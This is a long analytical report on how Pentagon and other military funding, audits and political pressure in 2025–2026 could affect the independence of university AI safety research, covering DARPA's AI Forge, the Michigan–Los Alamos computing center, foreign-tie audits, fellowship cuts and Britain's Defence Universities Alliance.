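AI Forge offers university researchers large amounts of computing power and access to leading AI models, which they often can't buy. A method that works on a small open model may fail on a much larger one, and a lab that can't run the larger model won't find out. In its first cycle, AI Forge provides access through the cloud, so universities don't have to build their own facilities. Much interpretability research requires examining a model's inner workings, and it isn't clear how closely teams will be able to do this with the companies' models. One of the first challenges was explicitly about studying systems from the outside.

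The program also pays for work that might otherwise not happen. Tracing where the parts of a complicated AI system came from and developing a test that certification officials can rely on are both slow and unglamorous. A company may stop once its customers are satisfied, before the work meets the military's needs.

The program encourages the use of Apache 2.0, a license that lets anyone use, change and sell the software with few conditions. A hospital could adopt a monitoring tool that the Pentagon paid for, and another lab could check whether it works. Researchers who object to weapons couldn't stop a weapons manufacturer from using the tool, but that is true of any software under such a license, whoever paid for it.

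Some supporters in the AI safety field make a different argument. They think alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, can reach government and military systems only if government, universities and companies work together. Publishing a good method may not be enough, because someone has to adapt it to how a military system works, and a researcher who never meets the system's users may solve the wrong problem.

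This argument is strong if the military will use about the same amount of AI whatever safety researchers do, because better methods would then make that use safer. But the organizers hypothesize, in both the NSF and DARPA announcements, that this research can "accelerate the adoption of AI innovations by industry and federal agencies." A more reliable targeting aid might make fewer mistakes per strike but also lead commanders to rely on it for many more strikes. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much use grows, what would have been used instead, and what one thinks of the strikes. The argument is therefore easier to accept for someone who supports the military's aims.

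### The case for caution

A lab that already works on one of the challenges probably loses little control over its agenda by joining AI Forge, since the money pays for roughly what it was doing anyway and the professor can choose the method. The challenges are also broader than the narrowly specified topics in the Air Force competitions that Howell and colleagues studied. A lab that changes direction to qualify gives up more independence. If many labs do this, research on how AI affects consumers, workers or people in a war zone could lose staff without anyone deciding that it matters less.

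The program's size limits this effect. DARPA expected to make several awards a year. Ten awards at the first-cycle cap would cost $15 million, a little over 1% of the Pentagon money that universities spent on computer science in fiscal 2024. But the field has few experienced researchers, and even a small program could occupy a noticeable share of them. The list of challenges may also influence researchers who never receive an award, because they can see from it what the government considers important. DARPA says it wants to steer the wider AI community toward capabilities vital for national security.

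The public terms on publication are encouraging. The work must qualify as fundamental research, and requiring open release of software would make little sense if the sponsors planned to keep the results secret. But a software license doesn't give a professor the right to publish results obtained with the software. Suppose a team's tool reveals that a leading company's model sometimes fails to follow its operator's instructions. The team might be free to release the tool, but the subcontract or the company's terms for access to the model might restrict what the team can report about the model. Outsiders can't rule this out until the contracts are public.

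The June request also described sharing results "among AI Forge forum participants," which is much narrower than publishing them. The later preference for open-source licenses would allow wider sharing and seems to be what the organizers now want. A university would still be wise to get a written commitment to that wider sharing.

Independence of judgment is more at risk. Awards last 12 months, and new solicitations should come about every six months. A team that wants to continue its work may therefore have to write its next abstract before it has demonstrated the results of its first project, and the same council will probably read both. Postdoctoral researchers on the project may need the next award to keep their jobs, which can affect how they describe a borderline result even if nobody threatens them.

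This pressure can make a system look safer than it is, but it may also tempt some teams to exaggerate flaws, because finding a serious flaw gives the sponsors a reason to fund more research. The least welcome finding is probably that a problem has no workable solution, or that the military shouldn't use AI for a particular job. Such a finding leaves the team with little to demonstrate and weakens the case for the next award. A university can reduce the pressure by promising to pay the team for a few months after the project ends. It has less control over its wider relationship with the Pentagon, which can also cut off a university over an unrelated dispute.

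Credibility depends partly on what the companies get out of the program. DARPA tells them that AI Forge is a way "to expand national security credibility" and to help shape the infrastructure that will verify the next generation of AI systems. Companies know a lot about how their models fail, and tests written without them might be naive. But outsiders trust a test less when the company that has to pass it helped write it. Some of the credibility the companies gain would also come from the universities, which built it up over many years and couldn't easily regain it if they lost it.

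The companies may get information about researchers too. The universities' June responses listed leading faculty members and research scientists, and DARPA planned to share the responses with advisers from AI companies once those companies joined. The organizers say they want more people to move between universities, companies and government. A professor who might want a job at one of the companies, or whose students might, has another reason to judge its model leniently. This incentive already exists in much of AI research, and AI Forge could make it somewhat more common.

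None of this shows that AI Forge's results will be biased, and no results have been published yet. The case for joining is strongest for a lab that already studies one of the problems and can read the subcontract before committing. It is weakest for a lab whose main value to the public is as an outside judge of the participating companies or of military AI. Even if that lab did the same research competently with AI Forge money, it could lose the trust that made its judgment useful.

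### The defense AI institutes

Congress has authorized a longer-lasting version of this arrangement. Section 224 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025, allows the Pentagon to set up one or more National Security and Defense Artificial Intelligence Institutes at universities. It doesn't require the institutes or set aside a specific amount of money for them. The text is in AGORA's archive of AI laws and policies, under *FY2026 NDAA, Section 224 ("National Security and Defense Artificial Intelligence Institute")* (2025).

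Each institute would focus on a basic scientific question or a broad problem in military AI. It would bring together universities, government bodies and companies, potentially including weapons manufacturers. It could manage data, provide computing power and train students. It could also run testbeds where users evaluate AI systems before deploying them, in which case a university would be testing products for its own sponsor.

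An award would last five years, and the Pentagon could renew it once for another five. This is much better for researchers than AI Forge's 12 months. A doctoral student could finish a thesis on a single award, and a team could report bad news in its second year without having to ask for more money right away. The pressure would build toward the fifth year, when the institute would need its renewal. By then the university might have hired professors and set aside a building for the institute, which would make the money harder to give up.

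The law requires competitive, merit-based review but leaves the other conditions to the Pentagon. It has no rules on publication, who would choose an institute's research topics, or whether companies could help govern it. A university that bids to host an institute would have to settle these points in its application and the award agreement. It would have the most bargaining power while the Pentagon was still comparing applicants, though competition may make it reluctant to use that power.

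A university that has refused all defense money can't host an institute on its own. Except for a small group of military colleges, the law limits eligibility to universities that already conduct Pentagon-sponsored research.

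## The University of Michigan and Los Alamos computing center

The University of Michigan plans to build a $1.25 billion computing center in Ypsilanti Township, outside Ann Arbor, and to let Los Alamos National Laboratory use most of it. Los Alamos built the first atomic bomb and still designs and maintains nuclear weapons. It belongs to the Department of Energy rather than the Pentagon, because the United States keeps its nuclear arsenal under civilian control.

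In the University of Michigan's *U-M, Los Alamos National Laboratory to jointly develop Michigan-based AI research center* (2024), the partners first presented the center as a place for AI research, but it isn't an AI safety program. It matters here because a shared building can affect a university's independence in ways that a grant doesn't.

### Who pays and who gets what

The University of Michigan's published answers to questions about the project divide the center into two parts:

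| | Federal part | Academic part |
|---|---|---|
| Floor space | 240,000 square feet | About 50,000 square feet |
| Main users | Los Alamos | Michigan faculty, staff, students and partners |
| Research | National research and security, including classified work | Unclassified work that researchers publish |

Los Alamos would therefore have about five-sixths of the floor space. It would also have roughly 90% of the computing and power capacity, according to *University of Michigan regents override community opposition* (2026) from the World Socialist Web Site, a partisan outlet that opposes the project. The center would use about 50 megawatts at first and could grow to 100. ExchangeMonitor's *Proposed UMich data center would support Los Alamos nuclear weapons research* (2026) reports that Patrick Fitch, a deputy director at Los Alamos, said in January that nuclear weapons research would be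 a big part of the center's mission, including research on plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear bombs.

The university would own the center, and Los Alamos would be a tenant. The university says that it will contribute $220 million directly and arrange $630 million in financing, and that the state will contribute $100 million and Los Alamos $300 million. But the Los Alamos money is uncertain. Giella (2026), in *Michigan community vows to fight back against billion dollar "data center"*, reported that the university's president had told a member of Congress that the laboratory had not committed any funds. A Los Alamos spokesperson told Giella that every activity would need a separate agreement, and that the classified center was not in the budget plans for coming years.

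Steven Ceccio, who leads the project for the university, said that Los Alamos would put in no money upfront but would help to cover the cost. The World Socialist Web Site took this to mean that the laboratory would pay rent. The $300 million may be what both sides expect the laboratory to pay later. In that case, the university would bear the loss if the laboratory paid less.

On November 19, 2026, the university's Board of Regents voted 7 to 1 to approve $785 million in construction costs. Construction should begin in late 2027, and the center should open in 2030 or 2031. Several things could still delay or stop the center. The township says it will sue (Samilton, 2026, *U-M Regents approve 'research computing center' in Ypsilanti Township*). In April the local utility authority put a 12-month moratorium on new water and sewer service to data centers and AI computing facilities. A state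 legislator has introduced a bill to take back the $100 million grant (Allnutt, *Lawmakers introduce bill to cancel $100 million University of Michigan data center*).

### The partners' case and the local objections

The university argues that its researchers need more computing than they have. Domenico Grasso (2026), the university's president, and Thom Mason, the director of Los Alamos, wrote in a joint letter to Representative Debbie Dingell that the center would give researchers "the computing capacity to solve the world's most complex challenges." They mentioned cancer treatment, drug development, extreme weather and the power grid.

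The University of Michigan says results from the academic part will be "published and shared broadly within the scientific community," which is nearly the wording of the 1985 directive's definition of fundamental research. It expects the center to create about 300 union construction jobs, more than 200 permanent research positions and 30 to 50 technical jobs. The two institutions have written nearly 2,000 papers together, so the center would extend a partnership that many researchers already find useful.

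The United States no longer tests nuclear weapons by exploding them, so Los Alamos uses simulations to check that aging warheads are safe and will work. Someone who supports nuclear deterrence, or just doesn't want testing to resume, can see this as a valuable public service. Grasso and Mason acknowledged that the center could help provide "nuclear deterrence options" for the military, but called modeling "fundamentally different from manufacturing, testing or producing nuclear weapons."

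The university's public explanations are weaker on secrecy. The university says facilities handling sensitive information are at specialized federal sites and not in university research environments. But in the same set of answers, it also describes a large building for classified research on university land.

One of its scientific examples is an AI tool that helps surgeons find leftover brain tumor tissue, which Michigan researchers developed with the computers they already had. This shows that computing is valuable, but not how much more the university needs. *University Approves Nuclear Weapons Data Center, Township Vows to Fight On* (Gault, 2026) reports that a student made a similar point before the regents' vote, asking why the university needed another center when it already had three. The student also objected to promoting nuclear warfare. A representative of the electricians' union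 spoke in favor of the project because of the jobs.

Many local objections have little to do with research. Residents worry about noise, water and the Huron River. The township has little say because the university is exempt from local zoning. The university also pays no property tax. The regents approved the first land purchase in October 2024, two months before the public announcement. In January 2026 a faculty governance committee discussed concerns that the university hadn't engaged enough with the community, according to the University of Michigan Faculty Senate's *GRAC Minutes 2026 01 22* (2026). Regent Paul Brown, who cast the only vote against the project, made the same complaint.

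The university has promised the area $5 million over five years. Township officials rejected the offer, as the title of Allnutt (2026), *‘We don't want your community benefits’*, suggests. The dispute has also made the university's expertise harder to use. The university is conducting the studies of the center's noise, air quality and effects on water. Its engineers may do this well, but their employer wants to build the center, and many of the people who will read the results already distrust the university.

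### The August 2026 report

The most detailed criticism of the center's possible effects on research came from within the university. On August 28, 2026, its Science, Technology and Public Policy program published *What happens when universities partner with weapons labs?* by Joy Rohde, an associate professor of public policy and history. The report compares public statements about the new center with the history of an earlier Michigan weapons laboratory and of Cold War science in general (Rohde, 2026).

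The earlier laboratory was at Willow Run, an airport where Ford had built bombers, about 15 miles from Ann Arbor. After the Second World War, the federal government sold the site to the university for $1 on the understanding that it would do military research there. Most of the work was classified, and the staff could not join the faculty. In the 1950s a committee of science and engineering professors failed to "agree on any basic justification" for the university's part in the weapons research. They considered ending it but decided the money was too good to give up.

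The committee recommended closer ties instead. The university gave a few Willow Run researchers joint appointments and used $250,000 from a surveillance contract for faculty grants. Psychologists, psychiatrists and philosophers then described their work on subjects such as stress and logic in terms of combat surveillance. In 1968 the faculty senate and the regents restricted secret research and barred contracts whose specific purpose was to kill or incapacitate people. The university gave up the laboratory in 1972.

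Rohde concludes that the new partnership ties Michigan to the nuclear weapons program even if its own researchers work on cancer or the weather. The best evidence is Fitch's description of research passing back and forth between the two institutions. He said "we want this loop to include large investments in national security," and that what researchers learn from other subjects "spins into nuclear weapons." Los Alamos had already given Michigan a five-year, $15 million grant for computing methods that model turbulent plasma and are useful for studying fusion power, stars and nuclear weapons.

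Los Alamos can read any published paper on plasma, wherever the author works. But with the center, the university would also use its land, credit and name to support classified weapons research. It would be doing so as soon as the laboratory moves in, whatever anyone on the academic side studies.

Rohde's other main conclusion is a prediction that the partnership will draw scientific computing at Michigan toward the questions that security agencies care about, and bring more secrecy and fewer international collaborations. She bases this mostly on what happened to physics and engineering during the Cold War. The center does not exist yet, so there is no evidence from it, and Rohde does not report any current researchers changing topics.

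The history only partly supports the prediction. Psychologists who relabeled their experiments to get Willow Run money may have kept doing much the same work. Defense agencies also supplied nearly all the federal money for physics around 1950, whereas Los Alamos now manages $40 million in research contracts with Michigan. Even if the university spent all of that in one year, it would be less than 2% of the $2.16 billion it spent on research in fiscal 2025. The prediction is more plausible for computational scientists who come to rely on the new computer, especially if civilian agencies keep cutting their grants.

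The new center also differs from Willow Run in ways that could help or harm independence. Los Alamos will pay its own staff, whereas Willow Run's researchers worked for the university, which had to keep winning military contracts to pay them. But the university now expects not to know most of what Los Alamos is doing. At Willow Run, a committee of university officials with security clearances reviewed the contracts. The 1968 rules might not have helped, since they covered research contracts and the university's main agreement with Los Alamos may be a lease.

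One of Rohde's comparisons is misleading. She writes that the university's support for Los Alamos will dwarf its investment in all its other research, because it is responsible for $850 million of the project and spent $699 million of its own money on research in fiscal 2025. But the $699 million is a single year's spending, while the $850 million is a one-time cost that includes the academic part of the center. Most of the $850 million is financing that the university hopes to recover partly through rent.

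Rohde also suggests an alternative model, the Phoenix Project, which Michigan set up in 1948 to study peaceful uses of nuclear science. It rejected federal money and by 1955 had raised $7.4 million in gifts, worth about $92.5 million today. Its grants supported the bubble chamber, a particle detector that led to a Nobel Prize. Gifts on that scale would not pay for the planned center, since the university's direct contribution alone is more than twice what the Phoenix Project raised. But the university's researchers would use only about a sixth of the center, and the cost breakdown gives no separate price for the academic part, so it is hard to tell whether Michigan could have afforded a smaller computer without Los Alamos.

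The university published this report on its own website, which is good evidence that a professor there can criticize the partnership openly. It is weaker evidence that the people whose independence is most at risk can do the same. A historian doesn't need time on the new computer or a Los Alamos grant, and an associate professor normally has tenure. A postdoctoral researcher in computational physics may need the computer time or the grant and lack tenure. Being free to criticize a decision also doesn't give a professor the power to change it. Rohde asked for a university-wide inquiry with a binding outcome, and less than three months later the regents approved construction.

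### How a shared building differs from a grant

Most of the work a grant pays for can end when the grant does, but Michigan would still have to pay for the building if Los Alamos left. If the university borrowed the $630 million at 5% interest and repaid it over 30 years, the payments would be about $41 million a year, though the actual terms may differ. Michigan could look for another tenant, but few organizations need a building designed for classified computing.

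The pressure to continue can start before anyone signs a lease. Michigan finished buying 124 acres on Textile Road in March 2026, while it was still considering the Willow Run site. In August it chose Textile Road, with good reason, because Willow Run is contaminated and building there could spread the pollution. But the purchase also gave administrators a reason to prefer the land the university already owned, and outsiders can't easily tell how much that influenced the decision.

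Joint appointments create a more personal tie. Michigan and Los Alamos have had a joint appointment program since 2024, in fields such as radiation detection and computational physics. A researcher who works at both places can bring back problems and methods that others at Michigan would not otherwise encounter. The same person may also advise students and help choose new colleagues, so the laboratory's interests can influence a department long after a contract ends.

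University leaders also acquire a stake in their partner's reputation. President Grasso signed a letter with the head of Los Alamos answering questions about nuclear weapons, and he will probably have to answer more for as long as the laboratory is a tenant. It would be odd, by contrast, for a university president to defend everything a grant agency does.

Suppose a Michigan team evaluates an AI model that Los Alamos uses to speed up its simulations, and finds that the model often gives wrong answers with high confidence in unfamiliar cases. The team did the work in the academic part of the center, used no classified data and is free to publish. But the administrators who decide its lab space and next appointments are also trying to renew the lease. The team could notice this even if nobody at Los Alamos complained. If the laboratory had only given the university a grant, those administrators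 would have much less to lose.

Los Alamos would depend on Michigan too. The laboratory is running out of space and water for computing in New Mexico, and a supercomputer is hard to move. The university could use this to get terms that grant recipients rarely get, such as a guarantee that the laboratory will have no say in who uses the academic computer or what they publish. The laboratory would find it easier to refuse once the university had borrowed the money and started building.

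## The Pentagon's leverage over universities in 2026

Michigan is tying itself to Los Alamos by agreement. But a sponsor can also pressure a university that has accepted only ordinary grants, by threatening money or programs unrelated to the research. In 2026 the Pentagon ordered 30 universities to audit their foreign ties, and it ended officer education and other programs at universities whose politics its leaders disliked. Neither campaign was about AI safety, but both affected whole universities, including several that do a lot of AI research.

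### The research-security audits

On August 17, 2026, the Pentagon told 30 universities to review their academic, financial and research ties with certain foreign organizations and report back by August 31. The universities had to assess whether those ties exposed sensitive or export-controlled research, and end any problematic partnerships. The Pentagon made this a condition of staying eligible for "future federal research funding." That is a bigger threat than losing Pentagon money alone, since most federal research money comes from other agencies.

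It isn't clear that the Pentagon could cut a university off from other agencies' grants. In a law firm's guide, *DoD Orders 30 Universities to Audit Foreign Research Collaborations*, Braverman, Schroeder and Tom (2026) advised universities to identify the legal authority for the request and to sort their foreign relationships by risk instead of ending them automatically. Two weeks in August left little time for this, especially at universities where professors arrange their own collaborations and administrators may not know about them.

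The Pentagon didn't name the universities or explain its choice. *Pentagon threatens universities that have ties to ‘foreign entities of concern’* (Harper, 2026) gives a list that includes Harvard, MIT, Berkeley and Johns Hopkins, along with much smaller institutions such as Drake and Bryant. Physics World pointed out that the Trump administration had already criticized prominent universities over antisemitism and diversity policies.

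The choice of universities only weakly supports the idea that the audits were political punishment. The Pentagon audited Harvard, MIT, Georgetown and Johns Hopkins, which had all lost officer fellowships in February, but not Brown, Columbia, Princeton or Yale, which had lost them too. It also audited the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill and Virginia Tech, which it had chosen in July to host its new fellowships. Attention from Congress may explain the audits of some lesser-known universities, such as Southern Illinois University Carbondale, which a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP had listed among the American partners of Chinese schools with ties to the defense industry.

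### The Section 1286 list

The audits mainly covered ties to organizations on the Section 1286 list, named after a section of the fiscal 2019 defense authorization act. The list names foreign institutions that the Pentagon believes make the misuse of American-funded research more likely. The July 2026 version has 130 institutions, most of them Chinese and the rest mainly Russian or Iranian (Hollingsworth, 2026, *Pentagon pushes ‘zero tolerance’ audit on foreign university partnerships*).

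Since fiscal 2026, the Section 1286 list has carried a funding ban. Under the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286*, the Pentagon can't fund fundamental research that involves collaborating with a listed institution or its employees, or using the institution's equipment. The ban therefore applies to work that the researchers intend to publish.

Some entries are easy to justify, such as the academies of the Chinese army, navy and rocket force. Others are large universities that do research in almost every field, including Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong and the University of Science and Technology of China. For Tsinghua University, the list includes only a center for security and strategy.

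Suppose a professor with a Pentagon grant wants to work with a researcher at Shanghai Jiao Tong who has developed a test for deception in language models. The professor can't use Pentagon money for this. The rules are less clear if the two collaborate on a separate project with other funding. The introduction to the list warns that collaborating with anyone affiliated with a listed institution "constitutes a compliance risk" and may hurt a researcher's eligibility for federal funding. But the Department of War's separate guidance for officials who review proposals says that co-authorship alone isn't a sufficient reason to deny funding, and that international collaboration promotes progress in fundamental research. A professor who reads only the warning will probably drop the project, but might go ahead after also reading the guidance and asking the research office.

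Experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Threat to US-China partnerships ‘damaging for both’* (2026) thought the steady loss of research ties hurts both the US and China. Lost ties in AI safety are also regrettable because a dangerous failure of a Chinese company's model may have effects outside China, so Americans benefit when Chinese researchers have good tests. But the two sides could share many of these tests by publishing them, without working in the same lab.

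### The security case and the evidence for it

The government argues that American taxpayers shouldn't pay for research that strengthens the Chinese military. In the Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026), its chairman, John Moolenaar, said that partnerships with Chinese institutions linked to the Communist Party or the army present "undeniable national security risks." Even open research carries a real risk, because a visiting partner can pick up practical skills, unpublished data and early results that never appear in a paper. The risk is smaller than in secret research, since the main findings will be public anyway.

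The best public evidence of a problem is a May 2025 report by the Pentagon's inspector general, since declassified. It found that two overseers were not enough to vet 27,000 research awards for ties to adversaries, according to Sternstein (2026), in *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties*. The Pentagon could therefore easily have missed harmful partnerships, but the finding doesn't show how many there were or whether any technology reached China through them. The Corson panel's finding that universities leaked little to the Soviet Union may not apply to China, whose universities have far more contact with American ones than Soviet ones did.

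The Pentagon responded that software would now screen the academics it funds, including AI experts. Automated screening makes sense with so many awards, but its usefulness depends on how often the software is wrong and who checks its results. If a tool wrongly flagged 2% of 27,000 awards, someone would have to clear 540 projects. David Cattler, who until September 2025 led the agency that screens people for security clearances, told Sternstein that such tools should help human analysts judge context and intent. Some academics feared a repeat of the China Initiative, under which the first Trump administration charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists with fraud and later dropped nearly all the charges.

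The audits added little public evidence. On October 19 the Pentagon announced that all 30 universities had dealt with the ties they had identified, through more than 80 "termination-related actions," or roughly three per university. Some of these actions were precautionary and involved organizations that weren't on the list. The Pentagon gave no breakdown, so an action could mean closing a joint laboratory or canceling a long-unused exchange agreement.

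Sarah Spreitzer of the American Council on Education told Hollingsworth that the council had helped to develop the first version of the list and that most of the council's members had since moved away from research partnerships with the institutions on it. The low average fits her account, but it would also be low if universities had missed some ties in their hurry. Spreitzer objected that the Pentagon was implying wrongdoing without evidence, and worried that it would hold universities responsible for partnerships that began before the list existed.

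The announcement gave no sign that any of the 30 would lose funding. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said that its work would continue and that universities with inadequate security were "on notice." Officials also praised seven universities, including Penn State and the University of Texas at Austin, for going "above and beyond." According to *Pentagon Says All 30 Audited Universities Cut Ties With Foreign Entities* (2026), Assistant Secretary Joseph Jewell commended them for not "settling for minimum compliance." A published list lets a university see what the ban covers, but if the Pentagon rewards universities for cutting more ties than the ban requires, research offices have a reason to end legal partnerships.

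### Harvard and Brown

In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "Harvard is woke; The War Department is not," according to Higher Ed Dive. The Pentagon's break with Harvard was narrower than that sounded, because the measures that followed mostly concerned the education of military officers.

| Date in 2026 | Where | What the Pentagon ended |
|---|---|---|
| February 6 | Harvard | Graduate-level military education, fellowships and certificate programs for active-duty personnel, starting in the 2026-27 academic year |
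| February 27 | Harvard, Brown and 20 other institutions | 93 Senior Service College fellowships, which let officers spend a year at a university or think tank |
| October | Brown | A partnership with the Naval War College in research, teaching and fellowships |

None of these measures canceled a professor's research grant, though the partnership at Brown included joint research. According to *Statement by Chief Pentagon Spokesman, Sean Parnell*, the Pentagon let officers already enrolled finish their courses. The fellowship program is also small, with about 80 officers in a typical year, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ’03 Axes Military Fellowship at ‘Elite Colleges’*. The article also notes that Hegseth had announced an end to all military attendance at certain elite schools, but the memo cut only this program.

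Parnell said that the affected universities diminished critical thinking, had significant involvement with adversaries or failed to provide a rigorous education. The Pentagon's break with Harvard may also have been politically motivated. Duke Law's *Defense Department Cuts Ties With Harvard University* reports that Harvard's talks with the administration over a wider settlement collapsed on February 3, three days before the break.

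Universities lost fellowships even when they did useful defense work. Harvard lost 21, MIT lost 7 and Carnegie Mellon lost 5. Ma (2026) noted in *Pentagon chief blocks officers from attending Ivy League schools* that the affected schools included the Pentagon's partners on AI and space.

The criteria for their replacements are more worrying for independence. The Department of War's February 27 memo, *Aligning Senior Service College Opportunities with American Values* (2026), lists 21 potential partners, including Liberty University, Hillsdale College and the University of Michigan. It says they meet several criteria, including "minimal public expressions in opposition of the Department." The memo doesn't say whether this covers only a university's official statements or also what its professors say and publish. Critics quoted in Insight Into Academia's *Pentagon Cancels Nearly 100 Military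 Fellowships at Ivy League and Elite Universities* called it a loyalty test.

The American Council on Education says in *Military Education Partnerships Under Review* (2026) that the Pentagon never released the analysis behind its decisions. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether any university lost its fellowships because of something its professors had said. The council also says the decisions did not affect officer training for undergraduates or the military's main tuition program. In July the Pentagon chose the University of North Carolina and Virginia Tech as the first hosts of the new fellowships (Swai, *Hegseth turns to University of North Carolina, Virginia Tech*, 2026).

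Brown's partnership with the Naval War College, also in Rhode Island, began in 2014. An early account, the U.S. Naval War College's *Naval War College, Brown University partnership grows*, describes joint panels and lectures, a new fellows program, and plans for more joint research and teaching. *DOD Ends Partnership Between Brown, Naval War College* (Blake, 2026) reports that Hegseth, in a November 9 speech at the college, complained that military colleges had become too much like civilian ones and said Brown was even more biased than Harvard and Columbia. Brown told Blake it was unclear how much of the work could continue. The university also disputed how the relationship had been described and hoped partnerships would resume, according to The College Fix's *War Department cuts ties with Brown over DEI, 'ideological' concerns* (2026).

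Brown University had already made a deal with the administration. Brown said the agreement restored its health research funding and affirmed its right to compete fairly for new grants. The deal didn't save the partnership, perhaps because the partnership wasn't a grant. A university that settles one dispute with the government may still be exposed in other areas where it depends on the government.

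Harvard and Brown were both on AI Forge's list of participants in late August. Harvard was listed six months after Hegseth's announcement, which suggests that the break did not extend to AI research. The list is less informative about Brown, because it came out before the Pentagon ended the partnership. The announcements and reports about the two universities don't mention AI Forge, so it isn't clear whether either university's position in the program has changed.

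### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon also used its leverage against an AI company, in a dispute about safety limits. Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the military but would not allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted the right to use them for any lawful purpose. On February 27, the same day as the fellowship memo, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would label the company a "supply chain risk." The label is meant for suppliers that an adversary could use to spy on or sabotage American systems.

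Anthropic sued in March. Later that month a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for the company's public stance. In April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. Neither preliminary ruling settled whether the label was lawful.

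Hegseth at first said nobody who did business with the military could do business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this might have included universities with defense contracts. Anthropic said the formal designation was much narrower and applied only when a customer used Claude directly in work under a Pentagon contract. The laws behind the designation deal with purchasing, so they would affect a university's contracts more directly than its grants. It isn't clear whether any university researcher had to stop using Claude.

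Even the narrow version could disrupt safety research. A lab that had spent a year studying Claude under a defense contract might have to start again with another company's model because of a dispute it had no part in. The dispute was also partly about whether current models were reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, which a university could test. Anthropic argued that they weren't. A lab that published evidence on this in the spring of 2026 would have been helping one side or the other in a lawsuit against its sponsor.

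### Changes to federal grants

Unlike Anthropic, a university team with one federal grant has neither the money to sue the government nor a large market outside it. The administration has also been trying to make grants easier to end. An August 2025 executive order directed agencies to have political appointees review new awards, and directed the White House budget office to revise the general grant rules so that agencies could terminate awards for convenience. In 2026 the administration proposed changes to federal grant rules, and universities objected.

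If agencies could end grants for convenience, as they already can with contracts, researchers would lose much of the security that grants give them. An agency could end a project after an unwelcome result without citing that result, and the researchers would find it very hard to prove a connection. The government has a legitimate interest in stopping projects that no longer serve a purpose, but it could do that by declining to renew them.

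Universities also worry about politics replacing merit in the choice of projects. In October 2025, Brown declined to join the administration's Compact for Academic Excellence in Higher Education, which offered universities favored access to federal money in return for policy commitments. Brown objected that the administration was considering criteria other than "the soundness and likely impact of research." Its refusal shows that a university can publicly refuse the government while still depending on it, though few would find it easy to do so often.

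### How the pressure could reach a safety lab

The Pentagon's most direct way to pressure a university is to punish it for what its researchers publish. The February memo shows that the Pentagon considered public opposition when it chose partners for officer education. There is no evidence that it did the same for research grants, and neither the audits nor the cut-offs were a response to an AI safety finding. But if a widely reported evaluation found serious faults in a military AI system, an official who had recommended the system could see the evaluation as "public expressions in opposition".

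Administrators may also become more cautious without any specific threat, which is easier to document. After the Pentagon updated its list, the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, which was not one of the 30 audited universities, sent its faculty a notice (Jackson, in *Faculty researchers encouraged to review updated federal research restrictions*). It warned that one restricted collaboration could affect the whole university's ability to get federal research money, and that the university might need to change its research and hiring processes. It didn't mention the Pentagon's guidance that co-authorship alone is not enough to deny funding. The warning may be prudent, but it gives colleagues a reason to care whom a professor works with.

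MIT's response to losing its fellowships was milder. The next day, it updated its homepage with material on its commitment to the military, including the fact that it had awarded 604 degrees to service members in five years. The Tech (2026), the student newspaper, called the update an apparent response to the loss. The update didn't require anyone to change their research, and an MIT spokesperson publicly expressed surprise at the cuts. But it shows a university adjusting its public image to suit a sponsor within a day.

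Self-censorship is the hardest to detect, because a researcher who avoids a topic leaves no rejected proposal or censored paper behind. Some of the best evidence comes from health research. In 2003, members of Congress and a conservative group attacked grants from the National Institutes of Health, many of them for research on sexual behavior and drug use. The agency defended the grants. The sociologist Joanna Kempner later surveyed 82 of the researchers involved and published the results in 2008. About half said they now removed potentially controversial words from their applications, and about a quarter had dropped entire topics. Around a tenth said the controversy had made them more committed to the work.

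Removing a word from a title may do little harm to the research, but dropping a topic reduces researchers' independence in choosing what to study. Kempner's survey relied on self-reports, and the researchers who felt most affected may have been more likely to answer. It also covered people whose own grants had come under attack, whereas AI safety researchers in 2026 mostly watched the government punish whole universities. That could frighten them less, or it could frighten more of them because nobody knows which statements could bring punishment.

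No comparable survey of AI safety researchers exists, so claims that they are censoring themselves remain unconfirmed. Some academics are willing to criticize military ties, as Joy Rohde did at Michigan six months after the Pentagon named the university as a potential partner. A better test would compare what AI researchers proposed and published before and after February 2026, at universities that rely heavily on the Pentagon and at those that don't. If only researchers at the heavily reliant universities moved away from subjects such as autonomous weapons and surveillance, that would be fairly good evidence of self-censorship, provided sponsors' funding priorities hadn't changed at the same time.

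## Joining and refusing outside the United States

In July 2026, 35 British universities publicly promised to do more for their country's defense, a month before the Pentagon ordered 30 American universities to audit their foreign ties. Elsewhere, universities and researchers have sometimes opposed military work. Many German universities have rules against military research, and Japan's main scientific body has discouraged it since 1950. In 2018, AI researchers from around the world boycotted a South Korean university over its joint laboratory with an arms maker.

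### Britain's Defence Universities Alliance

The Defence Universities Alliance links universities with the Ministry of Defence, the armed forces and the defense industry. The ministry planned for up to 20 founding members but accepted 35 of nearly 100 applicants. The Henry Royce Institute's *Boost for skills and research as 35 universities across the UK partner* (2026) lists Oxford, Edinburgh, University College London (UCL) and King's College London among the members.

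Cambridge, Imperial College and the London School of Economics are not members of the Defence Universities Alliance, but they did not necessarily refuse to join. Imperial applied, and the ministry turned it down without telling it why, according to *Imperial was rejected from the Defence Universities Alliance. We don’t know why* (Carrillo, 2026).

Members sign the Ministry of Defence's *The Defence Universities Alliance Charter* (2026). Their main commitments are to:

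- Actively increase research in fields relevant to defense and national security, "to support defence aims and objectives."
- Publicize their defense-related work and the importance of supporting defense.
- Promote defense careers as part of balanced, impartial careers guidance, and "allow and support" the attendance of defense companies and the armed forces at careers events.
- Help to provide courses that the defense sector needs, and train its existing staff.
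- Meet government standards for research security and resist foreign interference.

In return, members get advice on what the military needs, better access to ministers and officials, a chance to influence defense research policy, and closer relationships with defense companies. They don't get any money yet, but the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Universities Alliance Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) leaves open the possibility of funding that only members can get, or that members can get more easily.

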